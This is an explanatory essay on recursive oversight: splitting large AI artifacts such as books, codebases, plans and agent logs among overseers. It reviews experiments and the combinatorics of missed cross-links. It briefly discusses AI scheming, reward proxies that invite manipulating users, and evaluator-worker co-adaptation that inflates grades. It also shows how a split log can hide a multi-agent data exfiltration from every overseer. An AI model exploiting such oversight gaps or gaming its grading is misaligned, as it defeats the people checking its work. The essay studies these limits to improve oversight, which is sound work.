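# Overseeing AI work in parts when the work has no natural hierarchy

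## What is recursive oversight, and what does it assume about the work it judges?

Recursive oversight is a method for judging work that is too large for any one judge. Someone splits the work into parts, separate judges examine the parts, and another judge combines their reports into a verdict on the whole. Any part that is still too large goes through the same procedure. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, and responds to the worry that AI systems can produce more work than people have time to read.

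The *overseer* is whoever judges the work, either a person or another model. The *artifact* is the work being judged, which may be a book, a codebase, a plan or an *agent log* (the record of an AI agent's messages, tool calls and results). The *view limit* is the most material an overseer can read and weigh at once. Time and memory set that limit for a person. For a language model, it depends partly on how much text the model accepts as input and partly on how well it reasons over that much text.

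The view limit matters in training as well as in checking finished work. An AI system learns from a training signal, which measures how well it did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car drove well. But some tasks are "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. A person might judge economic policy by waiting several years and looking at growth, but learning from such late feedback is very slow. The usual substitute is a short-term proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a system trained hard on that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

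### The tree

In its basic form, recursive oversight arranges the work as a tree, with the whole artifact at the root and the smallest parts as the leaves. Each leaf is small enough for one overseer to read in full. That overseer sends a short report up one level, where another overseer reads a handful of such reports and writes their own. At the root, a final overseer reads the few remaining reports and gives the verdict.

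Books suit this procedure well. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), people judged summaries of whole novels they had not read, because reading each one first would take many hours (OpenAI, *Summarizing books with human feedback*, 2021). Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives figures for *Romeo and Juliet*. A model condensed the play's 25,433 words into 72 section summaries totaling 5,809 words, then summarized those in 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and then wrote a final summary of 116 words. A reader at the bottom level therefore reads about 350 words on average, a reader at the middle level about 830, and the reader at the top 692. Each level shortens the text by a factor of between four and nine, so a play ten times as long would need only one or two more levels, though it would need ten times as many readers at the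 bottom.

However, someone who checks the final summary against the 7 summaries below it works from less than 3% of the play's length and can't tell if those summaries omit something.

### Iterated amplification

The best-known training scheme built on such a tree is iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues. A human expert, H, receives a question that is too hard to answer alone. H writes a subquestion and a copy of an AI agent, X, answers it. After several rounds of this, H answers the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the combination of H and the copies of X, and they train X to give the combination's answer directly, without help. As X improves, so does the combination, which gives X better answers to learn from. At first X answers at random and H does all the work; later H mostly coordinates. Another model learns to imitate H's choices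 of subquestion, so the human doesn't have to take part in every round. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

They tested the scheme on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of H. One problem resembles a miniature codebase. The agent is given 64 assignments, each of which either gives a variable a number or computes it from two other variables with a known function *f*, and it must work out the value of one variable. To find *x*, the program looks up its definition, *f(y, z)*, requests the values of *y* and *z*, and looks up the result. The program splits the problem according to which variables depend on which, regardless of the order of the lines. In another problem, the agent must find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way connections, which has no reading order. The program requests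 the first point along the route, then the distance from that point to the destination, and adds one.

On all five problems, the agent learned at worst modestly more slowly than an agent trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. This suggests that an artifact without a reading order can still be overseen if somebody knows how to split the question. But in these experiments the researchers had written the recipe for splitting themselves, and an answer such as "*y* is 5" carries everything about *y* that the next step could need. Christiano and colleagues say the tests don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

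Their case for optimism about real tasks is that the scheme requires little. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, X can learn from them. The split can be clumsy, the copies can work one after another, and they have no office politics to manage. Training also discards the tree at the end, so the finished agent can treat a problem as a whole. This argument seems right for training, but I would not apply it to an overseer who must decide whether a plan is safe to carry out, or to anyone judging a finished artifact. An overseer who catches 10% more faults may still miss the one that matters, and that fault may well lie between the parts.

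### Factored cognition

Iterated amplification rests on a broader hypothesis, that people or models can do hard thinking as many small, self-contained tasks. *Factored Cognition*, by the research non-profit Ought, introduces this hypothesis with a thought experiment. With 15 minutes and a computer, you can answer some questions. You could answer many more if, during those 15 minutes, you could hand out 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes but works so fast that you see the answer at once. If every copy had 100 copies of its own, there would already be 10,101 of you after two levels, doing about 2,500 hours of thinking in total, with nobody spending more than 15 minutes. Ought asks which tasks, if any, such a team could not do.

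These workers "don't know the big picture", but people often solve problems by slowly acquiring one. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook has built up habits and concepts by working through hundreds of easier exercises. A helper who opens the book at that page for 15 minutes has none of this. Somebody would have to write down the student's understanding in pieces small enough to hand over, and it is not obvious how. Much the same is true of what a programmer understands about a codebase after working on it for three years.

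### What the tree requires of the work

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states two conditions for its training scheme. A person who cannot do the whole task must still be able to identify clear smaller components of any piece of it, and must be able to do very small instances, such as telling whether one line in a log file is suspicious. When the task is to judge a large artifact through short reports, this means that someone can find the parts and an overseer can judge each part without the rest. The reports must also keep whatever the overseer who combines them needs.

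OpenAI's example shows how quickly these assumptions become hard to meet. To defend a network of servers and routers, a person considers attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, and then how the two kinds of attack might interact. The last step is needed because of a *cross-link*, a dependence between two things that the split has put in different parts. Giving the cross-link its own task works well with two parts, which form only one pair. But ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting faults that involve three parts at once.

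Finding the right parts can be hard. For example, three agents might share one log, sorted by time. One agent asks for a table of customer records, a second exports it to a file, and hundreds of lines later a third uploads the file to an outside address. If the overseers divide the log by time, the request and the upload fall into different sections. If they divide it by agent, each overseer sees only one step, which looks ordinary. The useful part would be "everything that happened to this file", but nobody knows to ask for that before reading the log. Christiano and colleagues met the same problem when they considered how to identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. They wrote that answering requires understanding the entire document, but they hoped a person could split the question without seeing the whole document.

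Even when a codebase divides into obvious parts, an overseer can be unable to judge one part alone. For example, a function might insert text into a database command without checking the text first. This is harmless if every function that calls it has already checked the text, but if one has not, an attacker can take over the database. An overseer who sees only this function can't tell which is the case, so calling it either "sound" or "faulty" would be a guess. The overseer also needs the *interface*, which is the information about other parts required to judge this one correctly without seeing them. Here the interface is a single sentence, "all callers check their text", but someone has to establish that it is true, perhaps across forty files.

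When a plan is judged in parts, information can be lost as overseers report to the one who combines their judgments. Suppose two teams are preparing a product launch, and each team's section of the plan goes to its own overseer. Both overseers correctly report that their section is feasible, takes six weeks and stays within budget, but both sections book the only test laboratory for the same week in March. Each overseer saw the booking but had no reason to mention it, since it was unremarkable within one section. Longer reports would help a little, but an overseer cannot tell which details will matter to someone else, and a report that includes every detail is no shorter than the section. The combining overseer could ask the others which shared facilities their sections use, which is how iterated amplification would handle the problem, but they would have to think of the question.

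### The shuffled book

People questioned how far books resemble other work as soon as the book experiment was public. In an online discussion in 2021, one commenter thought the result was more about what models can do than about alignment. Someone from the project's side replied that the point was oversight, because the amount of human data required does not grow with the length of the book, or grows only logarithmically, and most concrete plans for overseeing powerful models seem to need recursive oversight of this kind. They added that without better ways to split work, people will have to judge a plan by whether it earned a high reward after it was run, because the plan will be too large to judge beforehand. The commenter accepted the connection for AI systems that pass plans to one another in ordinary language, but thought that supervising them would be more like summarising *Alice in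 Wonderland* with all its pages torn out and put back in random order.

The reply's writer had already conceded part of this, saying that in hindsight the team should probably have gone straight to harder decompositions. The writer's example was a character who appears in the second chapter of a book but not in the summary of the first. An overseer should be able to ask who this is and get an answer from a model that has read the first chapter. Asking is a good way to repair a cross-link in a novel, where a reader can see that a name is unfamiliar. The overseers of the launch plan had no such cue, because nothing in either section looked out of place.

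The comparison with a shuffled book is apt, but it may make the method look better than it is. A shuffled *Alice* still has a correct order. A patient reader could restore it by matching sentences that run from one page to the next, then summarise the book in the usual way. Some agent logs have a *hidden order* like this, because each agent worked in sequence and the shared log only mixed the sequences together.

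Most codebases, by contrast, have several equally good orders. An overseer can divide a web shop's code by folder, by feature (search, basket, payment) or by the path that a customer's data takes through it. An overseer who wants to know whether passwords leak should follow the data, while one who wants to know whether the basket works should examine that feature. Each choice separates some related code that the other would keep together. None of these orders is a lost original to restore, so the overseer has to choose one that suits the question, and may need more than one.

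Some artifacts may have no good split, because every division leaves more cross-links than short reports can describe. A contract of several hundred clauses could be one, if most clauses alter the meaning of many others and the question is whether any combination of them opens a loophole. The size of the contract relative to the view limit also matters, since a lawyer can consider ten tangled clauses at once and doesn't need to divide them. An overseer who has tried five bad ways of dividing a codebase will find it hard to tell whether a good way exists.

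## What happened when work was judged or done in parts?

### Books

OpenAI described its book-summarizing project as the first large-scale experiment in scaling up alignment techniques. A fixed program split the books and grouped the summaries, so nobody had to decide which parts belonged together. It cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), preferably at chapter breaks and blank lines. A model from the GPT-3 family, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, summarized each passage. The program then joined ten to thirteen neighboring summaries, the model summarized those, and so on, usually through three levels above the passages. When Wu and colleagues changed only the random number that placed the cuts, the final summaries were noticeably different.

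A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to follow alone, so the model also received as many of the most recent summaries of earlier passages as would fit. These summaries were the only information passed between parts. They are a decent guess at what a reader of a novel needs, since novelists usually introduce people before relying on them. But a codebase has no set reading order. Someone reading a function may need any of the files that call it, and the file stored next to it may be irrelevant.

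People provided the training signal by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. Splitting the work saved a lot of time, since a labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as one small task took. The saving depended on labelers comparing each summary only with the text directly below it in the tree. Above the bottom level, that text consisted of the model's own summaries, so labelers treated any mistakes in it as fact. Wu and colleagues would have liked labelers to check the original passage when a summary looked confused, and thought this might have limited the build-up of errors. They left it out because it would have complicated the software and the labelers' job, and because their models could read so little text at once.

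The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had never seen. Two people read each book, summarized it, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Human summaries averaged about 6. The best model scored a 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on just over 15%, and its average was well below the human one. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree, which is to be expected if each level adds its own mistakes to those from the levels below.

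The judging got worse too. Labelers agreed less with each other when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. So overseers near the root of a tree receive reports with more errors, which make their own judgments less reliable. More training at the upper levels did not fix this. A model trained only on the first section of each tree did about as well on full books as one trained on the whole tree, and the last model trained on whole trees did worse than the one before it, for reasons the team could not find.

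Many of the mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which a book builds up love or resentment through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary omits the theme, even if it is central to the book.

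Asking questions across parts could fix the first kind of mistake. The project member who wanted overseers to be able to ask about an unfamiliar character expected the plain tree to produce worse summaries than a model trained on whole books, and thought good summaries would eventually need such questions. Wu and colleagues had tried a rough version. They took 100 questions about books and film scripts and ran the whole tree again for each one, with the question attached to every step. By their own reading, 29 of the answers were clearly right, while only 10 of the questions were clearly answered in the ordinary summaries. But this method requires rereading the whole book for every question, and somebody must think of the question first. A reader would ask about the small signs of resentment only if they already suspected that the signs added up to something.

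One result is mildly encouraging for work that has no reading order. Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and their summaries ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. The second-ranked book was the only one that labelers thought had no plot. Wu and colleagues call this weak evidence, and six books is a very small sample. Still, it fits the idea that having parts that make sense alone matters more to the tree than having them in the right order. Chapters of a history book often make sense alone, unlike most late chapters of a thriller.

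### Film reviews

The book labelers could read everything directly beneath the summary they were judging. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought showed each judge only a few hundred characters. The artifact was a single film review by Roger Ebert, which might run to 5,000 characters.

An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using several subclaims, each supported by quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review then rated single steps. Some saw the subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all of them were true. Others saw one subclaim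 with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covers 2,722 judgments of 49 of these claim trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. With subclaims and quotations (about four steps per tree), the best-fitting settings accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, for a precision of 0.91. The same settings rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, for a recall of 0.42. Simpler trees, with quotations but no subclaims, had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36, but Ought doesn't treat the difference as established.

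Every step had at least four judges, who often disagreed widely, so Ought had to choose which judge to go by and how much confidence to require. Under the best-fitting settings, a step failed if roughly its most skeptical judge rated it below 23%. Ought found these settings by searching for them after collecting the data, but someone overseeing new work would have to choose them beforehand. With a less extreme judge (the 25th percentile) and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60, meaning that two in five accepted claims were false, in a sample where half were false to begin with.

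Requiring every step to pass also rejects more sound arguments as trees grow. If each sound step passes 80% of the time, independently of the others, a sound four-step argument passes 41% of the time, which is close to what Ought saw. Even at 99% per step, a sound 200-step argument would pass only 13% of the time. A large codebase would need nearly perfect judges or a more forgiving rule that lets more faults through.

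With the 25th-percentile judge and the 50% threshold, nine false claims got past the judges. In three of these trees, the evidence was ambiguous or figurative, and cancelling evidence caused trouble. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations in its favor called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had finished college. Ought describes the problem with two probabilities. The claim *S* looks fairly likely given only the quotation *q*, P(S | q) > 0.6, but very unlikely given the whole text *t* as well, P(S | q, t) < 0.1. The second expert had read the whole text but could reply only with a quotation of about 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough. In other cases, the evidence against the claim was spread across the entire review, so no short quotation could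 include enough of it.

Gaps in the evidence were more common, and the judges overlooked them in eight of the nine trees. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that its spread excited the reviewer, but not that the politics caused the excitement. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic approach to history. The second expert could not point out the gap because missing evidence can't be quoted.

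Some true claims failed because their support was spread out. For example, a reviewer may praise a film by spending a paragraph on the heroine's bad week (a racist patient at the nursing home, a stranger who spoils the plot of her book) without any single sentence saying that the film is good.

Ought expected larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words to help. A rebuttal could then state that the activists are adults and support this with several quotations. This seems right when somebody has already noticed the scattered evidence. But the second expert noticed it by reading the whole review, which takes a few minutes. In a codebase that nobody has read in full, the line that refutes a claim may be in a file that nobody connects with that claim.

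Most of the experiment's other limits made the task easier than real oversight. Ought's own staff wrote the claims, knowing the purpose of the experiment, and chose ones that suited small trees. The claims also stayed close to the text. Judges at the top of the larger trees could see up to 600 characters, compared with at most 400 for judges of the simpler trees. Even with this advantage, the larger trees were not clearly better.

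### A relay of programmers

Between September and November 2018, the same non-profit had divided work by time. A programmer spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, then handed the code and a shared document of notes to somebody new. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Most programmers did not have time both to understand the puzzle and to make progress on it, so they depended on someone before them leaving a small task they could do without understanding the rest.

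In the relay, 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours. They started 40 puzzles and solved four. Each puzzle got an average of only 72 minutes, or about seven turns, which may partly explain the low number solved. Only 25 puzzles had more than five players, and many chains stopped before a lone programmer would have finished. The organizers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on such puzzles, since they had made no rigorous comparison and practice might have taught the players better ways to divide the work. The project's leader later added that the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could have been to blame.

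We learn more about oversight from the longest chain than from the success rate. In it, 41 players made substantial progress on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers, but one line of their code set the wrong starting value for the record of which digits a number had already used. The bug was still there when the last player stopped. The players had spent nearly seven hours in total, several times as long as such puzzles took one person, and the organizers thought the program was too large and complex for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes. One player later explained that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code. More players would not have helped much if each had the same ten-minute limit.

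That player also remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything previous players had tried, with no clear next step. Reading them could use up the whole turn. Things went best when previous players had asked for something specific in their notes. On a puzzle about prime numbers, one had written that the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The player could write that in ten minutes without knowing what it was for. Other players began marking which notes their successors could skip, and some used their turns to tidy up. On another puzzle, the answer after 13 attempts was off by 0.00000001, and the website still marked it wrong.

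The relay is limited evidence about recursive oversight because the players produced work rather than judging it, and they worked in a single line where the next person could see everything. In 2019 the organizers switched to software that arranged tasks as a tree and showed each worker only one task.

### Would copies of one model do better?

One alignment researcher thought the relay's failure was entirely predictable. In a deliberately one-sided post, the researcher argued that anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people knows how badly humans split up thinking. Most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, the researcher wrote, but bureaucracies work poorly anyway because good coordination and good interfaces are scarce. The researcher gave the example of a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business wants and the lawyer knows the law,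 but an owner who also knew the law would usually end up with a better contract than the two of them together. People have not found a general solution to this problem, despite having had centuries to look and plenty of money at stake.

Someone who had designed hardware for a living made a related objection, that "all abstractions are leaky". An abstraction here is a simplified description of one part of a project that lets people working on other parts ignore its details. Ten people can design a better device than one, but in this person's experience they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge largely overlaps. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. The best fix for a problem with the laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone realizes that the customer needs something slightly different.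 Finding such solutions requires one person who knows about both areas.

Other commenters answered that groups clearly do achieve things that individuals can't, and that a team of AI copies would differ from a company in important ways. One argued from economics that nearly all theories of why firms and markets are inefficient assume that the participants want different things. Most of the inefficiency disappears from the models without that assumption, and copies of one cooperative model would want nearly the same things. Another defender, who had predicted before anyone played the relay that it would struggle, added two more differences. Elaborate procedures are expensive for a company because it has to train every employee in them, but designers can work out a protocol for a model once and every copy will have it. The team can also be enormous. If each copy may ask two subquestions, a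 hundred rounds of iterated amplification approximate a team of 2^100 copies, or about 10^30.

The critic accepted the point about protocols, but replied that if so much depends on them, proposals should give them a much larger place and researchers should already be testing practiced protocols on human teams. The critic doubted that size or shared goals would help. Bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and the critic had worked at startups of about twenty people that had plenty of coordination problems even though hardly anyone was angling for credit. Another commenter described a shared house whose members spent hours every week of the early pandemic negotiating what each of them could do, even though everyone was honest and wanted the same thing. Putting a price on infection risk finally helped, because each person then knew what an outing cost the others. The economically minded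 defender agreed that such communication is laborious, but thought this might not matter much when labor is almost free.

The critic also worried about which messages reach the top. In a very large tree, some copy will return an answer that is alarming and persuasive but wrong. Because each level chooses what to pass upward, the most persuasive messages travel furthest, even if every copy is honestly doing its best. A human overseer at the root would then read reports selected partly for sounding urgent.

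The book experiment offers some evidence on this dispute, because its tree already consisted of copies. A single model wrote every summary, with no careers or departments to protect, and it still turned a dance into a marriage proposal. Shared goals don't give a copy the information on pages it hasn't read. They also wouldn't have helped the two overseers whose teams booked the same test laboratory, but a protocol requiring every report to list the shared facilities its section uses would have. So the defenders seem to be right that practiced copies could beat a human organization, but the advantage covers only the kinds of cross-link that somebody thought to write into the protocol.

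### Later tests with language models

EleutherAI, a research group, tested splitting on arithmetic, where the links between steps are explicit. GPT-3 had to work out expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. When it gave the answer directly, it was right 15% of the time at the shallowest level of nesting and 1.6% at the deepest. When it wrote out the steps, it was right 66% and 17% of the time. The group then defined functions in terms of several copies of other functions, so that each question branched into more questions. Accuracy with splitting was 22% at one level, 5.7% at two and 0.9% at three, against 2.8%, 0.6% and zero without it. Splitting helped every time, but one mistake at any step could still make the final answer wrong. Current models rarely make mistakes on sums this small, but they may well make them on a step like "does this function check its input?", and checking a large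 codebase involves thousands of such steps.

More recently, Ou and Lapata (2025) tested summary trees in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, using Llama 3.1 models on 151 sets of American court documents and 194 recent books, all at least 100,000 tokens long. They note that repeated merging can amplify a model's false statements, so they also sent some of the original text up the tree. In one version a separate program extracted important sentences, in another a search tool found passages that matched the summary, and in a third the model cited passages itself. The models then used this text either as evidence to support the summaries or in place of them. Trees with original text beat the plain tree on nearly every measure. Summaries combined with extracted sentences most often gave the best results, and the model's own citations were the least useful.

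This is a good argument for giving overseers reports that quote the code or the log as well as describing it. But some of the largest gains came on measures that compare the summary with the source text, which favor a method that passes the source text along. The selection also happens at the bottom of the tree, where each passage is read alone. A sentence that seems unimportant there is not passed up, so the booking of the test laboratory would still be missing from the final report.

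Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to tell these losses apart. They compare the score that a split system gets with the ideal score, and write the fraction it keeps as a product of three:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_aggregator × ρ_model

The first factor, ρ_task, is the share of the ideal score that the best available combiner could reach from perfect reports of the permitted form. It falls below one when the reports can't include the cross-links. The second is the actual combiner's score as a share of the best combiner's, with both using perfect reports. The third is the share of the score that remains after the readers' mistakes. If all three are 0.9, the system keeps 73% of the ideal score. If ρ_task is 0.5, the system reaches only 50% even with perfect readers and the best combiner, and only a different split or different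 reports can raise that limit.

Researchers tested five models, including GPT-4o, on six tasks, splitting inputs of 128,000 tokens into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Splitting made little difference when the task was to look up a stored value. It helped when models had to find a particular number, answer questions or write a summary, and weaker models reading pieces often beat a stronger one reading everything. Splitting failed on a task that asked models to infer characters from dialogue, because the clues depended on one another across the whole script. Letting neighboring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens helped only marginally in the one model they tried it with. These models date from 2024, and the length at which splitting starts to help has probably changed a good deal since.

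The framework includes a proof that splitting works better than a single reader beyond some input length, provided that the single reader's loss grows faster than the input and the loss from splitting grows only in proportion to it. The second assumption is doubtful for code and plans. It requires the loss from links between parts to grow no faster than the input, but the number of pairs of parts grows with the square of the number of parts. If a fixed share of those pairs matter, the proof no longer applies.

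Xu and colleagues also came closest to testing protocols. They compared instructions that a planning model wrote for the readers and the combiner with simple instructions that told each reader to solve its own piece. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list, and the pieces are 1, 8, 9 and 3, 6, 7. If each reader reports its own second-smallest number, the combiner receives 8 and 6, but the right answer is 3. The planner instead told every reader to report its two smallest numbers. Planned instructions gave visibly better results on both tasks in the comparison. But this planner knew the exact question and could revise its instructions after seeing which examples had gone wrong. An overseer who wants to know whether anything is wrong with a codebase can't specify as precisely what readers should report.

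Developers can also train a model to split work. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) uses one set of weights for every agent in the tree, with separate training signals for splitting a task, solving it and evaluating the result. Separate signals address a risk in oversight by copies, where the same model writes the grading criteria and does the work. If success at the task rewarded both skills, they could adapt to each other, and grades would rise without any improvement in the work. With separate signals, the trained evaluator could pick better answers at run time, which raised success without further training.

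Even a well-trained team may face parts that are no easier to settle than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers an overseer who must decide whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals. One subtask is to decide how relevant a certain experiment is, and human experts may disagree about that. Splitting is still worthwhile if people can judge each subtask more easily than the main question. Combining the answers is harder, because their uncertainties can be correlated. If ten experiments rely on the same doubtful method, ten favorable verdicts provide little more evidence than one, and an overseer who sees only one experiment cannot know how many others share its weakness.

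A single agent can also lose track of cross-links. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes how this can happen when an agent reviews a company's software subscriptions and breaks the job into a tree of goals. While collecting usage data, the agent might notice that most activity on one tool comes from automated accounts, but carry only the human logins into its comparison, so that a heavily used tool looks idle. Or it might cancel a cheap tool that hardly anyone opens, which closes the budget gap but breaks a connection that another tool needs. An overseer who checked only whether the budget balanced would approve the cancellation.

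## When do links between parts prevent checking a plan part by part?

Any sizeable plan has links between its parts, and many of them are harmless. The caterers for a conference need to know how many guests are coming, but an overseer can judge the catering section with just that number, however complicated the invitations were. Links cause trouble when a short report can't summarize them or when nobody knows about them.

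### Nearly separate parts

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes when it is safe to study parts separately. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and poorly insulated partitions between the cubicles in each room. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. So each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the other rooms only "in an aggregate way". Once the temperature within a room has evened out, one thermometer is enough to measure it reasonably well.

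Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. In one precise sense, an artifact has a natural hierarchy if somebody can group its parts so that the links between groups are weak and act only through totals or averages. A conference budget is like this, because the overseer who combines the teams' budgets needs only each team's total. Simon thought most complex systems in nature were nearly decomposable, but suspected that this was partly because the others "escape our observation and our understanding". He noted an exception even in the economy, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors because consumers buy from nearly every industry. A shared test laboratory or an overworked senior engineer can have similarly strong links to most parts of a plan.

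Near-decomposability is less useful for oversight than it seems, because a plan can fail through one link among thousands, and that link can be weak by any ordinary measure, such as how often two teams talk. When predicting a temperature, ignoring weak links makes the answer only slightly wrong, which is usually acceptable. Simon also pointed out that an outline has no place for detailed relations between subparts of different parts. The double booking of the laboratory week is such a relation.

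In *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), the architect Christopher Alexander criticized planners for designing cities as strict hierarchies. He called a collection of groups a tree if any two groups are either nested or share no members. A *semilattice* also allows groups to overlap, as long as each overlap is itself a group in the collection. A tree on 20 elements can have at most 19 groups of two or more, while a semilattice on the same elements can have over a million.

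Alexander's best example is a redevelopment plan that divided Middlesbrough, an English city of 200,000 people, into 29 neighborhoods. The planner, Ruth Glass, then looked at where the users of one neighborhood's schools, clubs and post office lived. These areas overlapped, and they did not match the neighborhood. A product launch has the same structure. Each task belongs to a team, a week and a set of people who share some equipment, and a tree that keeps each team's tasks together splits up the other groups.

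Alexander also thought that people see trees even where none exist. Asked to remember an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball, you might group them as fruits and balls or as small and large, but Alexander doubted that you could picture both groupings at once. If this is right, an overseer who finds one sensible way to divide a plan may not look for another. But Alexander had no example of a semilattice city to show, and warned that overlap has to be the right kind, giving a garbage can as an example of the wrong kind. Harary and Rockey (1976), in *A city is not a semilattice either*, found this kind of analysis valuable but rejected Alexander's conclusion and some of the arguments. The definition of a tree is useful here whether or not planners should aim for semilattices.

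### How many overseers would it take?

Suppose a plan has 81 parts, each overseer can read only nine of them, and nobody knows where the cross-links are. Nine overseers can read the whole plan if it is split into nine groups of nine. Each sees 36 pairs of parts, so together they see 324 of the 3,240 pairs, or 10%. A sensible split will cover more than 10% of the pairs that matter, but only to the extent that the person who made it could guess the links.

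If each overseer reads nine of the plan's 81 parts, it takes 90 overseers to have every pair of parts read together by at least one of them. Each part has 80 possible partners, and an overseer who reads it sees only eight of them, so at least ten overseers must read each part. That makes at least 810 readings, or 90 overseers at nine readings each. An affine plane of order 9 achieves this minimum. It splits the plan into nine groups of nine in ten different ways, with one overseer per group, so that every pair shares a group exactly once.

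Some faults involve three parts. For example, two teams might be able to share a technician until a third team's delay moves one of their dates. Gordon and Stinson, in *Coverings*, give a lower bound, the Schönheim bound, on the number of groups of size *k* needed to cover every set of *t* parts out of *v*:

C(v, k, t) ≥ ⌈v/k · ⌈(v − 1)/(k − 1) · … ⌈(v − t + 1)/(k − t + 1)⌉⌉⌉

The half-brackets mean rounding up. For triples in the 81-part plan, 79/7 rounds up to 12, multiplying by 80/8 gives 120, and multiplying by 81/9 gives 1,080. So covering every triple takes at least 1,080 overseers, 120 times as many as a single split needs.

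A larger view limit greatly reduces the number of overseers needed. If each overseer can read 27 parts, 12 overseers are enough to cover every pair. Knowing the links helps too. If somebody lists 60 linked pairs, 60 overseers who read two parts each can examine them all, and fewer are enough if some of the pairs fit into one view. These figures are minimums, because an overseer who sees both parts may still miss the problem.

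### What a report can carry upward

Reports can recover some of the information that is separated when a plan is split among overseers. To work out the plan's cost, each overseer reports a total for its group, and the overseer above adds the totals. To work out when the work will finish, each overseer reports a date, and the overseer above takes the latest, provided that the groups can work in parallel. In both cases, a short report contains everything about a group that matters to the others.

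Clashes are harder to check. Suppose the company's facilities have 100 bookable slots, and the combining overseer must decide whether two sections book the same one. A section could book any of 2^100 sets of slots, so if its report is shorter than 100 bits, at least two different sets must produce the same report. Some slot belongs to only one of those sets. If the second section books only that slot, it clashes with one set and not the other, but the combining overseer receives identical reports in both cases. To let the overseer decide correctly every time, the report must therefore be able to take at least 100 bits, as many as a full list marking each slot as booked or free.

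That list is short for a section with three bookings. When the list is too long to send, the resulting loss falls under Xu and colleagues' ρ_task, so better readers would not reduce it.

### How much must cross each cut

When the links are known, *treewidth* measures how well a tree of overseers can handle them. An arrangement puts the parts into overlapping groups and joins the groups into a tree. Every two linked parts must appear together in some group, and the groups that contain any given part must form one connected piece of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. If you cut the tree between two neighboring groups, the two sides affect each other only through the parts that those groups share, so treewidth limits how much has to cross each cut.

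For example, suppose each part of the 81-part plan can finish on time, finish late or fail, and each link rules out some combinations (if the foundations are late, the walls can't be on time). An overseer wants to know whether the last part fails in any combination the links allow. If the parts form a chain, whoever checks the first 40 parts only has to report which of the three outcomes are possible for part 40, because the earlier parts affect the later ones only through it.

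Suppose the plan is a grid of nine teams and nine weeks, where each task is linked to the same team's next task and to the neighboring teams' tasks that week. A cut between two weeks leaves nine tasks on the boundary. The report must list which of the 3^9 combinations of their outcomes are possible, because listing each task's possible outcomes separately would not show which ones can occur together.

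Problems of this kind are constraint satisfaction problems. *Threshold Treewidth and Hypertree Width* (2022) gives the cost of solving one as

d^k · n^O(1)

where *n* is the number of parts, *d* is the number of outcomes each can have, *k* is the treewidth, and n^O(1) means some fixed power of *n*. With three outcomes per part, the first factor varies enormously:

| Arrangement of 81 parts | Links | Treewidth | 3^k |
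|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 80 | 1 | 3 |
| Nine-by-nine grid | 144 | 9 | 19,683 |
| Every part linked to every other | 3,240 | 80 | about 1.5 × 10^38 |

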